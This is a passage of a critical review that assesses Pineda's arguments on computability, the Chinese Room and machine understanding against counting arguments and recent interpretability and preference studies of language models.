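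A simple count proves that some functions have no shortcut. It takes 12 bits to pick out one of 4,096 functions, because 2¹² = 4,096. There are only 4,095 strings of fewer than 12 bits, so in any programming language at least one function has no program that short. At most 511 functions, or about one in eight, can have a program of eight bits or fewer. This is consistent with Church's thesis, which requires only that an algorithm exist. A Turing Machine can store the function's table on its tape and look up the answer.

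A real counterexample would need infinitely many possible arguments, as the halting function has, and nobody can write out an infinite table. In the 2019 version, Pineda wrongly equated the computable functions with those that fit in finite tables. This would exclude even ordinary addition. He corrected the error in the 2024 article, where he accepts that tables cannot compute functions that have infinite domains and no algorithm.

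Pineda is less consistent about what "more powerful" means. In the book he says that comparing modes of computing in general is a category mistake, yet he also calls the machine behind natural computing more powerful than Turing's because it interprets. In 2025 he sets a clearer standard, which is that a more powerful mode would have to compute functions that have no effective algorithm. He offers a thought experiment about a "computational demon" with such a mode, but nothing in the memory experiments meets that standard.

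### Can a machine understand?

Pineda's case against machine understanding rests largely on the American philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. The answers are good, but the person doesn't understand the questions or the answers. Searle concludes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding.

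The best-known objection is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand. Searle replies that by this reasoning a stomach, which also turns inputs into outputs, might understand too. Pineda agrees and adds that organs and artefacts have little or no entropy, and so little or no agency. But a defender of the room can reply that it answers questions, which a stomach cannot do. Entropy also does not reliably distinguish things that understand from things that don't, since Pineda's own random machine would have moderate entropy and he does not think it understands anything.

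Searle later argued, much as Pineda does, that computation depends on an observer, and so denied that the brain is a computer in its own right. Pineda tries to keep the idea that the brain computes by making the brain its own observer. He therefore needs to explain how the brain interprets itself, and that explanation is still missing.

Pineda writes that neural networks cannot express syntactic structure, the way parts of a sentence or formula fit inside one another. But he also cites proofs that a recurrent neural network can simulate any Turing Machine, so such networks can process this structure at least in principle. By 2026 there is ample practical evidence as well. Language models, which are neural networks, write long computer programs that run correctly, even though one misplaced bracket can stop a program from running. Pineda's claim that networks are poor at storing exact records,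 such as a bank's list of customers, is better supported, since engineers still use ordinary databases for that.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a model's internal activity as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity that represented Texas. When they replaced it with activity for California, the model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The same model often chose a rhyming word before writing the line that led up to it. These findings are hard to reconcile with Pineda's description of deep networks as linking perception directly to action with no real decision in between.

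He also writes that artificial agents have no interests or values. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices fitted a consistent ranking better. Such stable preferences can guide what a system does, so they are values in a practical sense. The experiment does not show that the models care about anything, and their choices can change with the wording of the question.

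Experiments on behaviour can establish what a machine can do and how reliably, while research on its internal workings can establish which states cause its answers and even whether its reports about itself depend on those states. In another study from 2025, Lindsey added the internal activity associated with a particular idea to a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models named the idea about 20% of the time. That is evidence of a limited ability to monitor internal states, but a system could have this ability without feeling anything.

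Pineda defines understanding as conscious interpretation, so no experiment of either kind could prove him wrong about it. He describes a view in which a robot would lack consciousness even if nobody could tell its behaviour from a person's. Present machines understand a good deal if "understanding" means using information correctly in new situations, explaining it and drawing conclusions from it. If it requires experience, nobody has a test for it. Pineda argues that we have no grounds for attributing mental contents to machines because we don't know how consciousness arises in brains. The same ignorance is a reason not to state as fact that computers know nothing and have no experiences, but he does so elsewhere in the book.
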